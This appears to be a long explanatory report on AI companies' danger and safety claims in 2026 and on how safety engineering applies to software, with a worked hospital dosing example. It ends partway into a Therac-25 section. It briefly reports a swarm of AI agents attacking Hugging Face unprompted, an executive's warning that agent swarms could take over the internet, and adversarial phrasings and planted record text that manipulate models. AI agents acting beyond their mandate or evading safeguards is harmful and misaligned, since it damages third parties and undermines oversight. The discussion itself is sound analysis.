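# When Is "Safety" a Meaningful Word for Software? AI, Dangerous Technologies and the Charge of Marketing

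## What the dispute is about

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it as a hazardous technology. They warn that their products could cause serious harm, they call their precautions "safety" work, and their leaders ask for watchdogs modelled on those for aircraft and nuclear material. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a counterpart to the US Federal Aviation Administration, while Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, favoured something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some critics hold that software cannot be safe or unsafe in itself, others that the comparisons mislead, and many suspect that all this language is a form of advertising.

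That suspicion grew in September 2026. In the second week of the month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two were "gambling with our lives", as Randall reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026). On 12 September Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had attacked Hugging Face, an AI research platform, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In an interview published the same day, Altman said that nobody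 should accept a risk of around 10% of "killing everybody" by the end of the decade. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) spread the remark through the financial press.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the document. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, or roughly $81 billion in total. OpenAI had filed its own preliminary papers in June, but Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

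"What do they have to gain?" Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked about the companies in a wire report on 27 September, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Burke that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before their stock market listings and the US midterm elections. He expected the largest companies to build a "moat" against smaller competitors, "using the safety as the reason". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the companies benefited because talk of extinction draws attention away from data centres, surveillance and the military use of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, observed that the companies were proposing to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight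 from that agency.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models. Burke's report is good evidence that the warnings could benefit the companies. It is much weaker evidence of what the executives intended, because it relies on the judgment of informed outsiders rather than internal documents. The argument from timing also fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose chief executive had postponed the company's listing two weeks before the report appeared.

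### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and medical equipment had a vocabulary for danger long before AI companies adopted parts of it. *Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property, the environment or anything else that those affected want protected. Traditionally, the term mainly covered physical injury. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, notes that his field has more recently added psychological well-being and the environment, and that people who discuss AI tend to include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions as well.

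A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under certain external conditions. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. In engineering, *safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated use and setting.

A pan of boiling water sits on a stove with its handle sticking out over the edge. The possible harm is a scald. The hazard is the hot water with a handle that someone can knock, and it exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. For a scald to happen, something else is needed too, such as a small child walking past. The size of the risk depends on how often children come through the kitchen and how badly the water would burn them. Turning the handle inward lowers the risk, though the water stays just as hot. In a restaurant kitchen that no child enters, the cooks might find the risk from the same pan acceptable.

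Their decision is part of the definition because whether a risk is "unacceptable" is a matter of judgment, not measurement. Habli insists on asking to whom a risk is unacceptable, and given what other considerations. He wants the people who would bear it, or representatives they trust, to help decide. AI developers have more trouble with the words "in a stated use and setting". An engineer can study how a car's camera might misread a "slow down" sign in fog because the camera's purpose is clear. A general-purpose AI product has no single purpose, and Habli complains that developers often deliberately avoid specifying one. Without a specified purpose, nobody can say with much confidence how likely harm is.

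Habli also distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns malicious harm. AI companies usually use "safety" for both. Amodei's list of risks, for example, includes bioterrorism and cyberattacks alongside the loss of control over AI itself.

### Models and systems

Most of the products in this dispute run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the science, programmers train the model on enormous quantities of text rather than writing rules for its answers. The training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its "weights") whenever its output is wrong, until it has learned patterns that are useful for many tasks. An inspector can check ordinary software against the instructions its programmers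 meant to write, but checking a model's safety is harder because its behaviour comes from training, and even its developers have trouble explaining why it gave a particular answer.

The *model* is the trained program, apart from the product and setting in which people use it. The *system* is the model together with the other software, equipment, people and procedures around it. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. If a developer adds a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies, the system behaves differently although the model has not changed.

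In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They proposed that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of a model, an interface and any other components the developer attaches. Habli considers safety a property of an arrangement wider than the system, which includes the doctor who reads an AI program's diagnosis and even the staff shortage that leads a hospital to rely on it.

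Where the boundary between model and system is drawn can decide who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a chatbot application in China whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had led the model to produce the material. Calling a model safe is therefore a different promise from calling a product safe, and advertisements seldom make clear which one a company is making.

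### Danger claims and safety claims

A *danger claim* is a developer's public statement that its own product or technology could cause serious harm, such as Amodei's forecast about the internet. A *safety claim* is a developer's public statement that its product or conduct is safe or reduces risk. OpenAI made one in late September 2026 when it held back a version of its GPT-6 Astra model, explaining that it had an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its makers intend. LBC's *Anthropic warns of ‘existential risks to humanity’ of AI in IPO plans* reported this safety claim within a few paragraphs of the danger claims in Anthropic's prospectus.

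Critics bring a different charge against each. They say that danger claims advertise power: if a product might seize the internet, it must be a remarkable product. Anthropic's founders came close to joining the two ideas themselves in their message to investors, which Western Standard's *Anthropic’s IPO filing cautions AI could pose risks to humanity* quoted, when they wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Amodei knows the charge and mentions in his September essay that people accuse the company of hype. (A prospectus is an odd place to look for boasting, however. Every company that goes public has to lay out its risks there, which gives its lawyers a reason to list dangers whether or not the list impresses anyone.)

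David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has a different objection to claims that AI is dangerous. He thinks they are used to bring about rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. In an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture".

The critics say that safety claims advertise trustworthiness. Rolfes described the large companies as positioning themselves as the safest bet for investors. Gary Marcus, an academic known for attacking AI hype, similarly said in June that talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public backlash, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

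A reputation for safety has commercial value. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to make AI companies compete on safety. In a later passage, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Amodei reports that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. The dispute is over whether companies' practices match their reputations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in the summer of 2026 that the largest of them had weakened key commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

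The charge that companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are needs different evidence from the charge that they exaggerate how safe they are, and sometimes the same fact supports one charge and weakens the other. The attack on Hugging Face supports Amodei's warning that such agents can do damage, and it is strong evidence against any assurance that OpenAI had them under control. A critic who cites the attack to show that the companies are careless will find it harder to argue that they invented their warnings.

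Companies often make both claims at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Anyone who accepts this has reason to fear the technology and to prefer a careful builder, and Anthropic presents itself as one. The argument may well be right, but it is also convenient for the company, and people who notice this tend to dismiss the argument without asking whether it is right.

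### Three questions that people run together

Whether software can be called "safe" at all is a question about what the word means, so test results and share prices are not relevant to it.

Whether a particular claim is true is a question of fact. Amodei worries that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet by sometime between March and September 2027. What agents can do by then will make his worry look better or worse founded. A year without a takeover would not refute him, because he wrote only that a swarm *could* be capable of one.

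Burke's report was mostly about motive, or why the speaker makes the claim. People can be sincere and wrong, or can profit from saying something true. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Burke that he fears AI could cause a catastrophe, yet he regards the companies' talk as a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent it. Sacks also distrusts the companies, but he dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Knowing that both men suspect the companies' motives doesn't tell a reader whether the danger is real. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some people read the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, but took Amodei at his word in order to look for flaws in the proposal itself.

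Motive still matters when the speaker's word is most of the evidence, as it is for models that only the company has seen. But motive is hard to establish, even from acts of restraint. Postponing OpenAI's listing looks like a sacrifice, and Altman gave safety as his reason. However, Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls that the New York Times had reported in June that the company was already leaning towards a delay, largely because shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX had tumbled soon after their debut. Both reasons may have contributed. Statements by employees are somewhat better evidence of sincerity, at least that of the staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have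 a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. A marketing department would not choose to make that admission, but it does not show whether his estimate is accurate.

### Who takes part

The participants approach these questions differently. Safety engineers such as Habli ask about the use, the setting and the evidence, and he is impatient with people who play down present dangers as well as with what he calls an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". AI researchers are divided. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known figures in the field, has made arguments close to those of Sacks. Company leaders have to address customers, recruits, legislators and now shareholders, often in the same essay.

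Critics of the industry object for different reasons. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. The Stop AI movement considers the companies' commitments empty, while Sacks thinks the companies' warnings are exaggerated.

Regulators and government testers have so far had little to enforce. In the United States, companies submit models to the federal testing agency voluntarily. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told Burke that AI lacks the universal standards for testing whether a product is safe that restaurants, financial services and aviation all have.

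## How engineers show that a system containing software is safe

Safety engineering began around 1950 in response to the dangers of space flight and some military equipment (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). Methods for software followed in the 1980s. Industries differ in the details but follow roughly the same procedure. Engineers define the system and its use, list the losses they want to prevent, find the hazards that could lead to them, and trace the causes of each hazard. They then set constraints on the system, add controls to enforce them, gather evidence that the controls work, and bring all of this together in a safety case, the argument that the system is safe.

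An imaginary hospital tool that uses a language model to suggest drug doses can serve as an example. The figures for it are also imaginary.

### The system, the loss and the hazard

The tool suggests doses of certain antibiotics to doctors who treat adults on general wards. These drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient whose kidneys slow down needs less of them. When a doctor starts an order, the model reads the patient's record and proposes a dose, which the doctor accepts or changes. The hospital's ordering software checks the dose against a table of limits and stores the order. Later a nurse gives the drug.

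All of this belongs to the system, along with the laboratory that measures kidney function. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) advises drawing the boundary wide enough to include any accident-causing conditions that designers can address. But the intended use should be narrow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should behave properly. General-purpose models usually come without one, which Khlaaf, like Habli, sees as an obstacle to judging their risks. Children and intensive-care patients are outside the dosing tool's domain, so good results on adult wards are no reason to use it for them.

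The loss to prevent is a patient's death or serious injury from an overdose. The hazard is an active order for more of a drug than the patient can safely take. The order itself does no harm, but a nurse may give the dose as written. "The model makes a mistake" would be a worse description of the hazard, because many of a model's mistakes are harmless and a dangerous order can arise without one. A full analysis would also cover doses too small to cure the infection, especially since a tool that blocks too many orders could cause them.

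### Two routes to an overdose

The model might confuse two drugs and suggest three times the right dose. If the doctor is in a hurry and accepts it, and the limit table has a wrong entry for that drug, the order goes through.

An outdated kidney result could lead to the same hazard. At 8 a.m. the model calculates a dose from yesterday's result, the newest in the record, and the doctor checks and approves the dose. At 10 a.m. the laboratory posts a new result showing that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. At noon the nurse gives the approved dose, which is now far too high.

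Engineers often map such routes with a *fault tree*, a diagram with the hazard at the top. They trace the hazard to its possible causes, then trace each of those to its own causes, until they reach basic faults such as a sticking valve. Branches meet at an "or" if any one cause is enough, and at an "and" if all the causes must occur together. In the hospital's tree, the hazard arises if the model errs *and* the doctor misses the error *and* the limit check misses it, *or* if an outdated result causes all three failures.

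Engineers can also add probabilities to the tree. Suppose the model suggests an overdose in 1 order out of 1,000, the doctor misses 1 such error in 10, and the limit check misses 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three happen on one order is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100, or one in a million. At 200 orders a day, a dangerous order would get through about once in 14 years. But the model, the doctor and the limit check all rely on the same kidney result. If that result is dangerously out of date for 1 order in 10,000, a dangerous order gets through about every 50 days. McDermid and colleagues call this a common cause failure, and a tree that leaves it out would give the mistaken estimate of 14 years.

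Engineers also search for causes in other ways. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each component, ask how it could fail and work out what would follow. In a hazard and operability study, they consider deviations from what the designers intended, such as a dose that arrives late.

### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

Nothing breaks in the case of the outdated result. The laboratory reports on time, the model calculates correctly from the record, and the doctor, the software and the nurse all follow the rules. Making any of these parts more reliable would not have saved the patient. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has based much of her work on accidents like this. The first of her lessons that Dobbe presents is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". It is not necessary because an unreliable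 system can fail harmlessly. A dosing tool that crashes every afternoon may be safe if doctors then go back to printed tables.

Dobbe gives the example of a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", and that its design allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), describes a program for finding high-risk patients that used the cost of their past care to measure how ill they were. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but failed to see that their choice of measure would cause it.

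Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a process and relies on a picture of that process's state. Accidents often happen when the picture no longer matches the process, as when the order at 11 a.m. is still based on the patient having working kidneys.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the theory's method of hazard analysis. Once the analysts have named the losses and hazards, they draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask how it could be unsafe, using four kinds of error that Dobbe lists. The dosing model could suggest a harmful dose, fail to suggest a reduction when one is needed, suggest the next dose too early, or let a course of treatment run on too long.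 The analysts then look for reasons each of these might happen, and here they would notice that no information flows from the laboratory to an order that a doctor has already approved. The diagram can extend upwards to managers and regulators, such as a manager who cuts the number of pharmacists because the hospital now has a dosing tool.

STPA is good at finding ways an accident could happen, but it does not estimate how often they will occur. Leveson thinks risk may often be better understood without probabilities. A hospital deciding which control to pay for first would still want a rough idea of frequency, and a fault tree can provide one if its inputs are sound. Khlaaf considers fault trees unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random. That objection is stronger against a fault tree's probabilities than against its diagram, which is useful even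 without them.

### Constraints, controls and evidence

Engineers turn the hazard into a constraint by requiring that no order remain in effect if its dose is more than the patient can safely take at the time. This is different from requiring the model to suggest the right dose. Khlaaf accuses AI developers of confusing the two kinds of requirement and treating a system as safe because it does what they intend. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has an ordinary requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement not to cross the line if doing so would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

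Some constraints affect how developers train the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, so the developers penalise the model for such choices during training. Training alone can't enforce this constraint on the wards, so the hospital needs other controls.

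| Control | What it guards against | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train and select the model for accurate doses | Errors by the model | Results on a fresh sample of the hospital's own orders, with pharmacists judging each answer |
| The doctor reviews each suggestion | Errors by the model | A trial on normal shifts with planted errors, counting how many the doctors catch |
| The ordering software blocks doses above a limit | Errors by the model or the doctor | Pharmacists' review of every limit; tests just above and just below each one |
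| The software suspends an order when a new kidney result arrives, until a doctor confirms the dose | Outdated results | Tests with late, missing and corrected results; records of how quickly doctors respond |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, call a component like the limit check a guard. A guard is a simple component, built by conventional methods, that checks the output of a machine-learned one. They warn that a guard is only as good as the information it uses. In a self-driving car, a guard that relies on the main system's picture of the road inherits that system's mistakes, so one of their remedies is an emergency brake with its own radar. The hospital's limit check has the same weakness if it uses yesterday's kidney result.

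### Safety integrity levels

How much evidence a control needs depends on how much the hospital relies on it. Many industries express this as a *safety integrity level* (SIL), a term from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The level applies to a particular safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure rises, and not to a whole product. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the ranges:

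| Level | Probability of failure on demand (function needed at most once a year) | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ (below 1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ (below 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (below 1 in 100) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (below 1 in 10) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

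Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the control to the risk they can tolerate. The nuclear industry has argued for decades over where to set the tolerable figure. Suppose a chemical tank without a shutdown valve would burst from pressure once every ten years, and the tolerable rate is once every 5,000 years. The valve may then fail in no more than one of every 500 emergencies, which puts it in SIL 2. A dose check that runs 200 times a day belongs in the hourly column, although medical software has its own standards.

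### Why software faults are not random

An engineer can test a large batch of valves, count the failures and work out a failure rate. Valves fail at random because parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are *systematic*, meaning that each follows from a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and will recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. If a mistake in a program makes it misread micrograms, it will misread every dose written in that unit, on every computer in the hospital.

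Software can have a failure rate because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors also appear unpredictably. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that in one sense the term doesn't apply, since a program is either correct or incorrect. On a ward where doctors write 1 order in 500 in micrograms, the faulty program fails once in every 500 orders. The same program would have a different failure rate on a ward where doctors used micrograms more or less often.

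Running backup copies of a program helps little, because identical programs make identical mistakes. Engineers have tried having separate teams write different versions and taking the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

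Standards therefore often set levels of rigour for development instead of requiring a measured failure rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, lets a company use "development assurance" when its system is too complex to test exhaustively. The company defines and checks all the requirements, then verifies that the design meets them. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be.

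Careful development makes faults less likely, but nobody can say by how much. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a team whose method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects. Given no other knowledge, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, which is little assurance if a failure would kill people. The paper also argues that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers set them for everything else. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical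 testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Development assurance is harder to apply to a language model because its behaviour comes from training. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such components as opaque to analysis, so engineers rely much more on testing for the dosing model.

### What testing can prove

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after *n* clean trials, at 95% confidence, a statistician sets this chance equal to 5%:

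(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

A computer could run 30,000 dosing cases overnight, but pharmacists would need 1,000 hours to check the answers at two minutes per case. Even then, at 200 orders a day, the hospital would know only that the model makes a dangerous error less often than about once every 50 days. A guard would reduce the risk further with less work.

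Aviation has a far stricter target. FAA guidance calls for any catastrophic failure, normally meaning the loss of the aircraft, to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure may cause such an outcome. The target needs to be this low because the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

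By the formula above, proving this rate through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years for one machine, or 114 years for 10,000 copies tested at once. (The formula would require 30 billion hours here, because 95% confidence takes a failure-free run about three times as long as the average wait.) Littlewood and Strigini conclude that someone who has watched a system run for a billion hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run for another billion without failure.

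Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable only slowly. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Progress is slow because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

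Manufacturers justify the one-in-a-billion figure by combining failure rates for physical parts with backups and fault trees, and they rely on development assurance for the software. When Littlewood and Strigini quoted the requirement in 1993, they noted that it excluded software faults. Nobody had measured software to that standard, and the figure is not a precedent for measuring AI to it.

Butler and Finelli found, however, that testing is feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs and can process them quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of the testing time falls from a million years to about 16 months. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. A dosing model is closer to this case, provided that the other assumptions behind the formula hold.

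### Adversaries and updates

One assumption is that the test cases resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Adversaries make this problem much worse because they choose their inputs. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets a harmful answer from a public chatbot. A test of 30,000 random phrasings has a 97% chance of missing it. But someone who searches for the phrasing and finds it can reuse it and post it online, and for anyone who uses it the failure rate is close to 100%. The dosing model is less exposed, but it reads patients' records, and an intruder could plant text in a record to manipulate it.

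The formula also applies only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Regaining confidence requires running the new version for a long time. AI suppliers replace their models often, and the hospital would have to repeat its 1,000 hours after each replacement unless it had good grounds for thinking that the old results still applied. It could ask the supplier to keep one version unchanged, but it would then miss improvements. The hospital's staff will change too. Doctors who have seen a thousand good suggestions may check the next one less carefully, which would make the results of the trial with planted errors out of date even if the software hadn't changed.

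### The safety case

At the end of this work, the engineers write a safety case. For the hospital's tool, they might claim that it is acceptably safe for the listed antibiotics on adult wards. They would argue that the team has found the serious hazards and controls each of them, and would attach the evidence for every control. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses in the argument, asking, for example, whether the planted errors were typical and who confirms suspended orders at night, when one doctor covers four wards.

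British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli and colleagues recount. Regulators moved from prescribing methods to setting goals, and operators had to show how they met those goals. The approach spread after other disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and, most recently, the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned. Habli and his colleagues recommend safety cases, but concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

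### Carrying the methods over to AI

AI developers have begun to write their own safety cases, although Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse them of changing what such terms mean. These cases usually concern what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, rather than a particular use of it. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, as opposed to the traditional "downstream" analysis of a product in its setting.

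They doubt that the upstream kind can stand alone. Car safety standards allow engineers to analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three advised on such an analysis of an electric motor and found it hard, because some cars would have a motor for each wheel and others only one, on the rear axle. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

Habli and colleagues propose a single argument that draws on both the developer and the deployer. The developer would supply evidence about the general-purpose model, such as capability tests and outside audits, and the deployer would add the hazards and controls of the setting. This seems workable for the dosing tool if the supplier is willing to share what it knows. Kroll and colleagues also believe the older methods apply to AI, and reject the idea that it is too novel for them. They consider good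 scores on safety or alignment tests necessary, but say these describe only one component of the system.

Dobbe (2025) goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because general-purpose AI has no specific intended use. But a developer can sometimes support a narrower claim that holds for every use. One argument McDermid and his colleagues describe is "inability", meaning that the model is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This kind of argument becomes weaker as models improve, and developers then have to rely on controls.

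The old problem of common causes may be the most useful idea to carry over to those controls. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that screens its answers, and then multiply the two small chances of failure. But if the filter is itself a language model that learned from similar text, the wording that gets past one may well get past the other. McDermid and his colleagues suggest using the idea of common failures to judge how strong such safeguards are. Testers would have to count how often both fail on the same request, because even thorough tests of each one separately would not show this.

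## Whether software on its own can be called safe or unsafe

The hospital's dosing tool had a stated use, a setting and a list of controls, so its engineers could argue about whether it was safe. A language model that has just been trained has none of these, and some writers conclude that it is a mistake to call such a model safe or unsafe. A few say the same of AI in general. Their reasons differ, and they don't all mean the same thing.

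### Laptops, hard disks and phishing emails

Andrew Ng (2025) compares AI safety to "laptop safety" in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*. Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, was writing during a summit in Paris at which the US Vice President, J.D. Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety. People do good and bad things with laptops, Ng reasons, but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe. AI also has countless uses, he argues, so whether it does harm depends on how someone chooses to use it. He wants to stamp out harmful uses such as fake pornography of real people and unsafe medical diagnoses, but he would rather speak of "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use applications. He also has a political aim, since he believes the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park slowed European AI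 development without making anyone safer.

Jeffrey Snover, the engineer who created Microsoft's PowerShell, wrote *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) just after attending a workshop on STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents. He argues that systems can be safe or unsafe but components can't. AI is a component, in his view, so asking whether it is safe is a category error, like saying that the number seven is heavier than four.

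His main example is a hard disk. A hospital's system is unsafe if the disk holds the only copy of its patient records, but it may be safe if the same disk belongs to an array that copies the records to distant data centres. It would still be unsafe if all those centres were in Miami when a hurricane arrived. He also describes a model that sorts pictures into "hot dog" and "not hot dog", whose mistakes hurt no one. The risk would be much greater if the same model recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them.

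*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model lacks the information it would need to tell whether its output will be used for harm. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, but the text is usually ordinary, such as a request to read an attached file before an urgent deadline. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would concern biology in general. They also apply it to disinformation, because a propagandist can take an accurate news summary and add misleading context later. They want most defences placed where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

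Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also say the argument has exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think this trade-off is worthwhile, but that it would be hard to justify stopping models from writing emails.

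Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. To be safe is to be free from unacceptable risk of harm in a particular use and setting.
2. Software does harm only through something else, such as a machine it controls, a network it can reach or a person who acts on its output.
3. The same software can lead to harm in one setting and to none in another.
4. The software has little or no information about which setting it is in.
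5. Therefore nobody can establish, by examining the software alone, that it is safe or unsafe.

Ng and Snover rely mostly on the third step, and Narayanan and Kapoor on the fourth. The modest reading of the conclusion is that "Is this software safe?" has no answer until someone names a use and a setting. The ambitious reading is that nothing about the software itself makes it safe or unsafe, so people who work on the safety of models are working on the wrong thing. Snover leans towards the ambitious reading when he calls the debate about models a distraction from the engineering of systems. But the five steps support only the modest one. The ambitious reading also requires showing that replacing one piece of software with another makes little difference to the risk.

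### One fault in two radiotherapy machines

The best historical evidence for the argument comes from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

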